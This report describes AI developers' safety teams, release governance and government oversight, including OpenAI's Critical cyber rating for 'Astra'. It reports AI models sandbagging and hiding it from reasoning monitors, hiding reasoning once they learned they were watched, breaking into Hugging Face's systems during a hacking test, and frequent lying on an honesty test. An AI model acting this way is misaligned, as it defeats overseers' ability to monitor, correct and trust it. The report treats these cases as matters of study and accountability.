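# Internal safety teams at AI developers, and public scrutiny of military and intelligence access to their models

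## Frontier developers, safety teams and the public bodies that deal with them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, also covers three Chinese firms (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and France's Mistral. Seven outside experts graded the companies on their safety practices, and the highest grade was a C+, given to Anthropic.

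Frontier AI developers mostly rely on their own employees to check their models. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes new cars into walls, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. In September 2026, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

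### What a safety team does

A safety team is the staff inside a developer whose job is to find, measure and reduce serious dangers from its models. "Serious" has a narrow meaning here. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the industry's Frontier Model Forum, focuses on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and models that act dangerously on their own, for instance by improving themselves.

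The team works from a safety framework, the developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. A framework depends on its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards. One example is the point where a model gives real help to someone with ordinary biology training who wants to make a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute complains that some frameworks put no numbers on their thresholds, which leaves room to argue about what counts as real help and whether a model has crossed a threshold.

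When a new model is nearing release, staff start with threat modeling. They work with specialists to identify who might misuse the model, what skills and money those people would have, and at which step the model would make a difference. Then they test the model for the relevant abilities. A cyber test may have the model attack a simulated company network. A biology test may compare how far novices get with and without the model, which researchers call an uplift trial. Much of the work goes into elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance, because testers could otherwise underestimate how dangerous it is.

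If the model crosses a threshold, the team builds safeguards. It can filter weapons material out of the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or run a classifier, a second program that checks the conversation for dangerous requests and answers. It can also restrict the riskiest abilities to customers whose identity the company has verified. None of these safeguards is fully reliable. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the biology that helps an attacker also helps a vaccine researcher, so heavy filtering makes the model much less useful for legitimate work, and that a little retraining can restore knowledge a developer has erased. Developers therefore combine several safeguards. They then use their own staff, outside testers and bounties to look for weaknesses, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

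The work continues after release. Classifiers flag suspicious use, staff look into it, and the company closes accounts.

The team also supplies much of the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The card is often outsiders' main evidence of what the team found, but the company decides what to include, subject to any legal requirements.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. It may begin weeks before the model's system card appears. Engineers may have the model write the company's code and run experiments, with wide access to the company's computers, so a badly behaved model can do damage before any customer uses it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use "rather than after", which suggests that the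 tests have tended to come late.

Outsiders easily mistake security, policy and legal staff for the safety team. Security staff protect the company's networks and, above all, its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Their work overlaps with safety because a thief with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Policy staff deal with lawmakers and often help to draft the usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with the models. Lawyers handle contracts, liability and compliance. A company can be well staffed in all these departments and still have hardly anyone testing its models for catastrophic risks. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

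### The public bodies

Four American and two European bodies handle much of government's business with frontier developers. Some of the American bodies have recently changed names because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

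The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Its parent institute, NIST, sets out its remit in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new name. The center is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It gets $10 million a year and has no permanent leader. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House. Two unnamed former officials later told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

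The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a similar job and about eight times the budget. It tests leading models before and after release, using access that developers grant by agreement. In mid-2026 it reported having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That July the prime minister moved it from the science department to the center of government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the aim was to drive AI strategy from there.

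The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. Models that can find and exploit software flaws are relevant to both jobs. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, though its deputy director did not say which companies take part.

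The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. It runs the armed forces and includes the NSA. Frontier developers deal with it mainly as a customer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military use of their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

The Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA. In October 2026 President Trump also put the current director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member, and the group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

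The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, it doesn't need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Only about 40 of its more than 140 staff work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

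### What classification hides

American officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret when they judge that its release would damage national security. A person needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to read classified material, and passing it on can be a crime. It is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Courts and congressional committees can see some of it under special arrangements, but they usually cannot make public what they learn.

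Classification lets the government judge an AI model by a standard the public cannot read. The NSA's director decides whether a model's hacking ability has passed a classified threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Classification can also keep information from the developer's own staff. An engineer without a clearance cannot find out what an intelligence agency does with a model the engineer helped to build, and a safety team cannot monitor use that it cannot see. Even a chief executive can be left not knowing how a model was used, because of secrecy or distance from the customer. The Future of Life Institute notes that after a strike in the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Anthropic's Dario Amodei conceded that he did not know what part the company's system had played in it.

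The government withholds much information that is not classified. CAISI's remit is to run unclassified evaluations, yet it stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain models performed, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. The center has still released draft guidance for measuring uplift, on which NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027. In September the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalized the month before, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Citizens can request unclassified documents, though the exemptions for trade secrets and internal deliberations are broad.

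### Testing, buying and influencing

News stories often report that a government has "access" to a model. The word covers very different dealings.

Officials sometimes test a model to learn what harm it could do in the wrong hands. They ask for access early, perhaps with the safeguards switched off, and produce findings. CAISI's agreements, which allow evaluation before public release, are of this type. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements have covered OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026.

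Sometimes the government is just a customer. An analyst who uses a model to summarize intercepted messages learns little about the model's dangers and isn't trying to. The contract and the usage policy matter here, and so does whether the developer can see enough to know that the customer is following them.

Governments also sometimes influence what a company builds, releases or permits, which requires no access to its model. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost a contract by refusing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security under an export-control directive. The Future of Life Institute records both episodes.

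People confuse testing, buying and influencing because the same institutions do more than one of them. The Commerce Department houses CAISI, to which developers voluntarily give unreleased models to test, and it also issued the order against Fable 5. The NSA tests models for hacking ability and has its own uses for that ability. CAISI has signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI when the government buys it. A developer that opens its model to testers has to consider that other officials at the same institution may be customers, or may have the power to shut the product down.

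Backing a test with an order gives it force that a voluntary test lacks. But a company that fears the order has a reason to show the testers less, and outsiders who see a release delayed can't easily tell whether the cause was a danger, a contract or a dispute.

### What makes a check effective

Any check on a frontier developer, whether a safety team, a government tester, a court or a newspaper, is effective if it can see the problem, has the power to stop it, does not answer to those it checks, and leaves evidence that others can examine.

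To see a problem, reviewers need access to the right model at the right time and the skill to test it well. They also need the power to stop work even when the people in charge want to go ahead; being able to give advice is not enough. Their independence depends on who pays, promotes and dismisses them, and on who can edit their findings. They need to show their evidence because they can be wrong too, and nobody can correct their mistakes without being able to inspect their reasoning.

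It is hard for any single check on an AI developer to combine inside knowledge, independence, expertise, standing and evidence it can make public. A safety team sees more than anyone, but the company pays its members. A journalist is independent of the company but relies on what people choose to leak. An intelligence agency may have the expertise and standing to be heard, but much of its evidence stays classified. A weakness in one check is tolerable if another makes up for it, so the weaknesses to look for are those that all the checks share.

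The easiest gap to overlook is the one between a safety team's ability to detect a danger and its power to stop a release. Suppose a developer called Larkfield is two weeks from a launch. Its safety team tests the new model on a copy of the software that runs a city's water pumps, and the model takes control of the pumps in four of twenty runs. Larkfield's framework sets the threshold at a single success. The team got the model early, tested it properly and wrote a clear memo. But the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, who must only "consider" the team's advice, and a rival is launching the same week. The chief executive reasons that a new classifier ought to block such requests, and releases the model on schedule even though the classifier is only half tested.

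Larkfield is invented, but real companies have somewhat similar arrangements. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal review body. The institute also found that it "remains unclear" which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

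## Who decides whether a model is released

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, or names someone else to decide. Before that decision, other people test the model, write reports and make recommendations. The company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes these steps in detail.

### From test to launch at OpenAI

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could cause it: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes a known kind of harm much more likely, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a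 new kind of threat, for example by helping an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst existing ones. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development for a Critical model.

Staff begin with automated tests. Each has a warning score, fixed in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of the troubleshooting skills that a novice in a biology laboratory would lack. Most of the warning scores match what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, beat three of the four. It beat one of those three only because OpenAI counted its many refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63 percent to 90, above the warning score of 80. OpenAI also suspected that two of the tests had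 become too easy to be informative. It rated Astra High as a precaution.

Such tests depend on the model trying to do well. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the cases on one test and none on another. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing this.

Staff put the results into a capabilities report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. Staff also write a safeguards report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and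 proposes changes. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group can only advise. The chief executive can reject its recommendation, accept the remaining risk, or decide without hearing from the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who opposes a launch therefore depends for reappointment on the people who want the launch.

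The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. But the framework doesn't make the committee's approval a condition of release, so the board could end up trying to undo a launch that has already happened. As a smaller check, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so they can find out whether the leadership overruled its advisers.

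The standard that all these people apply is loose. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for requiring only that safeguards for a High model "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that could fit any level of danger. Because the standard is so vague, the outcome depends more on who applies it.

### How the other developers decide

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied for most of 2025, staff wrote a capability report and a safeguards report, much as at OpenAI, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, had to make the decision together. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief scientist, became the officer in 2024. Requiring a second person's approval provided some check, though that person was also a founder. The two then informed the board and the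 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the board. Any change to the policy itself needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, relies on regular risk reports. These must also cover any internally used model that poses significant risks beyond those of the public models. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic for promising third-party audits but wants it to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

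At Google DeepMind, the Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The early 2025 version named three internal councils that might make that judgment but did not specify which would make the final decision. The institute's complaint about who can halt a deployment there stems from this gap. It wants the company to appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits.

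All three frameworks now cover internal deployment to some degree. Google DeepMind added this coverage in an update. OpenAI covers an internal model if it is an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) and is a substantial advance in capability. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. The company still decides what counts as "substantial" or "large-scale", at a stage when few outsiders know that the model exists.

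Under Meta's framework, as first published in 2025, senior executives decide whether to release a model and consider whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta has since published more on how it identifies risks, but still lacks a way to audit whether it follows its own rules. xAI also has thresholds, but according to the institute, no procedure connects crossing one with the decision to release, so they are effectively non-binding.

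### Exceptions by interpretation

A company that wants an exception to its framework can decide that the rule doesn't apply. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has followed.

In August 2025, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a coding model that acts on its own may pose a greater risk of escaping control.

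OpenAI's case is less clear-cut. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without all the safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself that critics thought the framework required. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The framework partly supports this reading, because its description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy. But the adjacent list of required safeguards has no such condition, and it calls for protection against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) before any large-scale internal deployment. The critics' reading is better, and even on OpenAI's reading, a safeguard would depend on a measurement that the company could not make reliably.

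Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. On February 12, 2026, it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

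In all three cases, the company that wanted to release the model also interpreted the rule. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle such a dispute before launch.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy rested on "if-then" commitments, under which the company would pause if a model reached a certain level of danger and the matching safeguards weren't ready. The promise didn't depend on other companies pausing too, though the policy left room to relax the safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without them. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause.

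Gallagher reports the reasons two insiders gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown while rivals kept building, so everyone involved had reason to hope the tests would come out negative. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Kaplan told *Time* that it made no sense to bind only Anthropic while competitors were "blazing ahead".

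In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing firms that pay for training wouldn't tolerate a commitment that cut into returns. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost" and said the retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally.

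Karnofsky's argument is good, but it counts at least as much against letting a company judge its own models as against the promise to pause. If someone else decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, wishful thinking inside the company would matter less. Kaplan's argument is harder to answer. A company that pauses alone gives up a great deal, and its pause may do the world little good if others carry on. Gallagher largely accepts this, and concludes that the standards should come from outside the companies and apply to all of them, as accounting standards do. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued, on the contrary, that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to write good standards.

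More recently, the companies have said they would pause together. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers all depend on several well-funded companies in the United States, China and elsewhere stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger or end a pause.

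Just before California's frontier AI law took effect, Anthropic also published a second framework for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. So a developer can make detailed promises in one document and have regulators hold it to those in another.

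### When a rival releases first

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Safety experts disagreed about the revised framework, though some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

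The argument for such a clause is about marginal risk. If anyone can already get help with an attack from a rival's model, withholding a second model that offers the same help protects few people. But a second model is rarely just a copy. It may have more users, different weaknesses, or abilities that combine with the rival's in ways nobody has tested. A requirement for safeguards "stronger than the rival's" also becomes easier to meet as the rival's safeguards weaken. If two companies each stay slightly safer than the least careful competitor, both can end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

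OpenAI's framework has a less conspicuous way to reach the same result. The Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate. That part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival's behavior influenced the judgment.

Other developers have made similar allowances. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another company was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would do little good unless others adopted them. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which has a similar effect because an ability is no longer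 unique once a competitor sells it.

### The bodies above management

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls the company that builds and sells its models. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to oppose the plan. In return, it made a series of commitments to them.

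Under these, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The Preparedness Framework describes a weaker role, in which the committee reviews decisions and the full board reverses them. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' returns. The foundation appoints those directors and can remove them.

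The two boards overlap heavily, however. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the undertakings required only two directors who did not, allowing a year to meet that requirement. The attorneys general can demand information and go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments, but they don't review models and have no say over a particular launch.

The public doesn't know whether the committee has ever stopped a model. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. This makes the committee's power hard to assess, since outsiders can't tell whether it often forces changes in private or never objects.

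The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of the board. They cannot block a model themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to block it or to replace a chief executive who refused to. The Trust appointed Jay Kreps to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025, but its appointees are not publicly known to have stopped a release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic intended this as a safeguard in case the arrangement failed, but it means that the Trust's independence ultimately depends on investors continuing to accept it.

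The Future of Life Institute graded the developers on governance and accountability, a category that includes company structure and whistleblower protection. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

A stock market listing by itself leaves these powers in place, though a company may rewrite its charter when it prepares for one. Listing has a larger effect on who can sue and over what. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders need 2 percent of the shares to enforce that balance in court or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a listed company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, many more investors can therefore sue. Listed companies must also report regularly on their risks, and investors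 can sue if a company has misled them, so giving a false account of its safety testing becomes riskier.

A stock market listing also makes delay more painful, because postponing a launch can lower the share price the same day and reduce the wealth of employees and executives who hold shares. Nor does a listing guarantee outsiders much influence. Meta and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, have been public for years, but their founders still control most of the votes.

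### The "Critical" rating for Astra

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework for the first time. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised that at that level it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but it hadn't written that standard. The examples of safeguards in the framework's appendix are for High models, and in April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model.

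The first signs came soon after some of OpenAI's other models, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to secure its research systems. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

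OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run was on hold and that many tasks involving Astra remained paused. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected those teams to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Staff who work on the problem every day can therefore stop a particular piece of work inside the company, but this power does not extend to the launch of the product. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it watched.

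On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching levels that the framework had treated only as hypothetical. Two weeks later, on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and stated that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on August 28.

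The evidence for the higher rating was strong. OpenAI set Astra to attack a widely used web browser, with experts supervising but forbidden to offer ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. There was some evidence against the higher rating. Irregular, a security firm that OpenAI brought in, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of 226 hard hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model. OpenAI cautiously chose the higher rating anyway, despite the delay and expense it brought.

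It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. Smaller-scale work on Astra continued under the new controls. In OpenAI's defense, the promise applied only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and it started specifying them as soon as it recognized the danger. But the framework contains no Critical standard to compare those safeguards with. OpenAI wrote the requirements during the same weeks it was working to meet them, then judged that it had met them. It may have judged well, but nobody outside the company could have shown otherwise.

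OpenAI put substantial safeguards on Astra. The model refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Four private firms tried to get around the protections, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. A new system monitored the model's reasoning and actions while customers used it and could stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features at first. OpenAI also added a behavior test that the model had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted access.

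The system card is fairly open about the remaining risk. The monitors run while the model works, so harm can occur before they intervene. Astra was also better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, one of the main things the monitors read. OpenAI had mostly seen this when testers told the model to evade the monitors. In one experiment, though, Astra wrote down less of its reasoning after merely learning that a monitor would read it. In that experiment, a monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every break-in.

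OpenAI released Astra on September 3. According to the card, an internal safeguards report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. That follows the framework's procedure, but the card's account of the approval doesn't identify who decided or say whether anyone dissented. None of the company's three announcements in August and September mentions the Safety and Security Committee, which had the power to halt the release over the chief executive's objection.

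OpenAI has since given the same Critical rating to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that both models can break into its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, eleven weeks after it first released a model at a level that once called for a halt. The card has separate sections on internal deployment and on the tests behind the rating.

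## The resources and independence of safety teams

Most safety teams can't block a release, so they have to persuade the people who can. To do that, they need enough skilled staff, enough computing power to test a model properly, access to the model while there is still time to change it, and a manager whose main job isn't releasing the product. Outsiders know little about how well the main developers meet any of these needs.

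### What the developers disclose

For its index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name their technical safety teams, describe each team's work and estimate its technical headcount. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+" people for its Safety Center. The published answers include no team names for Google DeepMind, and xAI didn't respond to the survey. There is therefore no public figure for how many people work on safety at any of the five main developers, or for their share of the staff. UK AISI, a publicly funded body that does similar testing, does publish such a figure.

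The main developers also don't publish how much computing power their safety researchers get. These researchers use the same specialized chips as the people who train the models. They have to run a model many times to find its best performance, and they may need to train one themselves to study how models come to misbehave. OpenAI has estimated the cost of monitoring, but that estimate covers only one safeguard and doesn't show how much computing power its researchers have. OpenAI also told the institute that its foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year for purposes including independent testing and safety research, but this investment doesn't provide more chips for the company's own testers.

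More is known about the time allowed for safety testing. Sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch that year. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson said the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous". In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that "release cycles have come down greatly", as Zeff reported in *Wired*.

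Testers also need the version of the model that will be released. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had released the same version of their latest flagship model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model. Small changes are probably harmless in most cases, but only the company can tell whether they are.

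One of the most demanding safety tests is to retrain a model to be good at a dangerous task and then measure how well it does. OpenAI had promised to do this, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, noticed in April 2025 that the promise was missing from the new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told the institute that it did no such testing on GPT-5.5. It instead tested a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and argued that this was enough because customers never get the weights, which is a fair argument as long as nobody steals them.

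### OpenAI's teams, from Superalignment to Preparedness

The most detailed evidence about resources comes from OpenAI, largely because so many employees have left and spoken publicly. In July 2023 the company announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team's task was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

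OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the 20 percent of computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set computing budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Superalignment's budget was far below 20 percent, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

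The promise was also almost too vague to enforce. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. It also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity then grew fivefold, the pledge would come to 4 percent of the new total. Still, Kahn's anonymous sources all agreed that the team received nowhere near 20 percent of even the 2023 amount. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

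Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, though one thought the trouble had started earlier. That month, Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work. He and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it wanted these researchers to work within its wider research arm rather than in isolation.

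Others left after them. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April. He estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) were left. This is one former employee's count and doesn't cover everyone who worked on the safety of existing products. It also doesn't measure how much of the work continued, and some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. But the named departures were senior enough to matter, and included John Schulman, another co-founder, who went to Anthropic.

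In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving after more than six years, partly because of limits on what he could publish. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for it. The company moved the team's staff, whose number isn't public, to other teams.

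By then OpenAI had created another team, Mission Alignment, which Altman announced on September 25, 2024. Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher, led it. Its job was to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so it was more an internal advocate than a testing team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had transferred all seven members elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the reassignments. Achiam left the company five months later.

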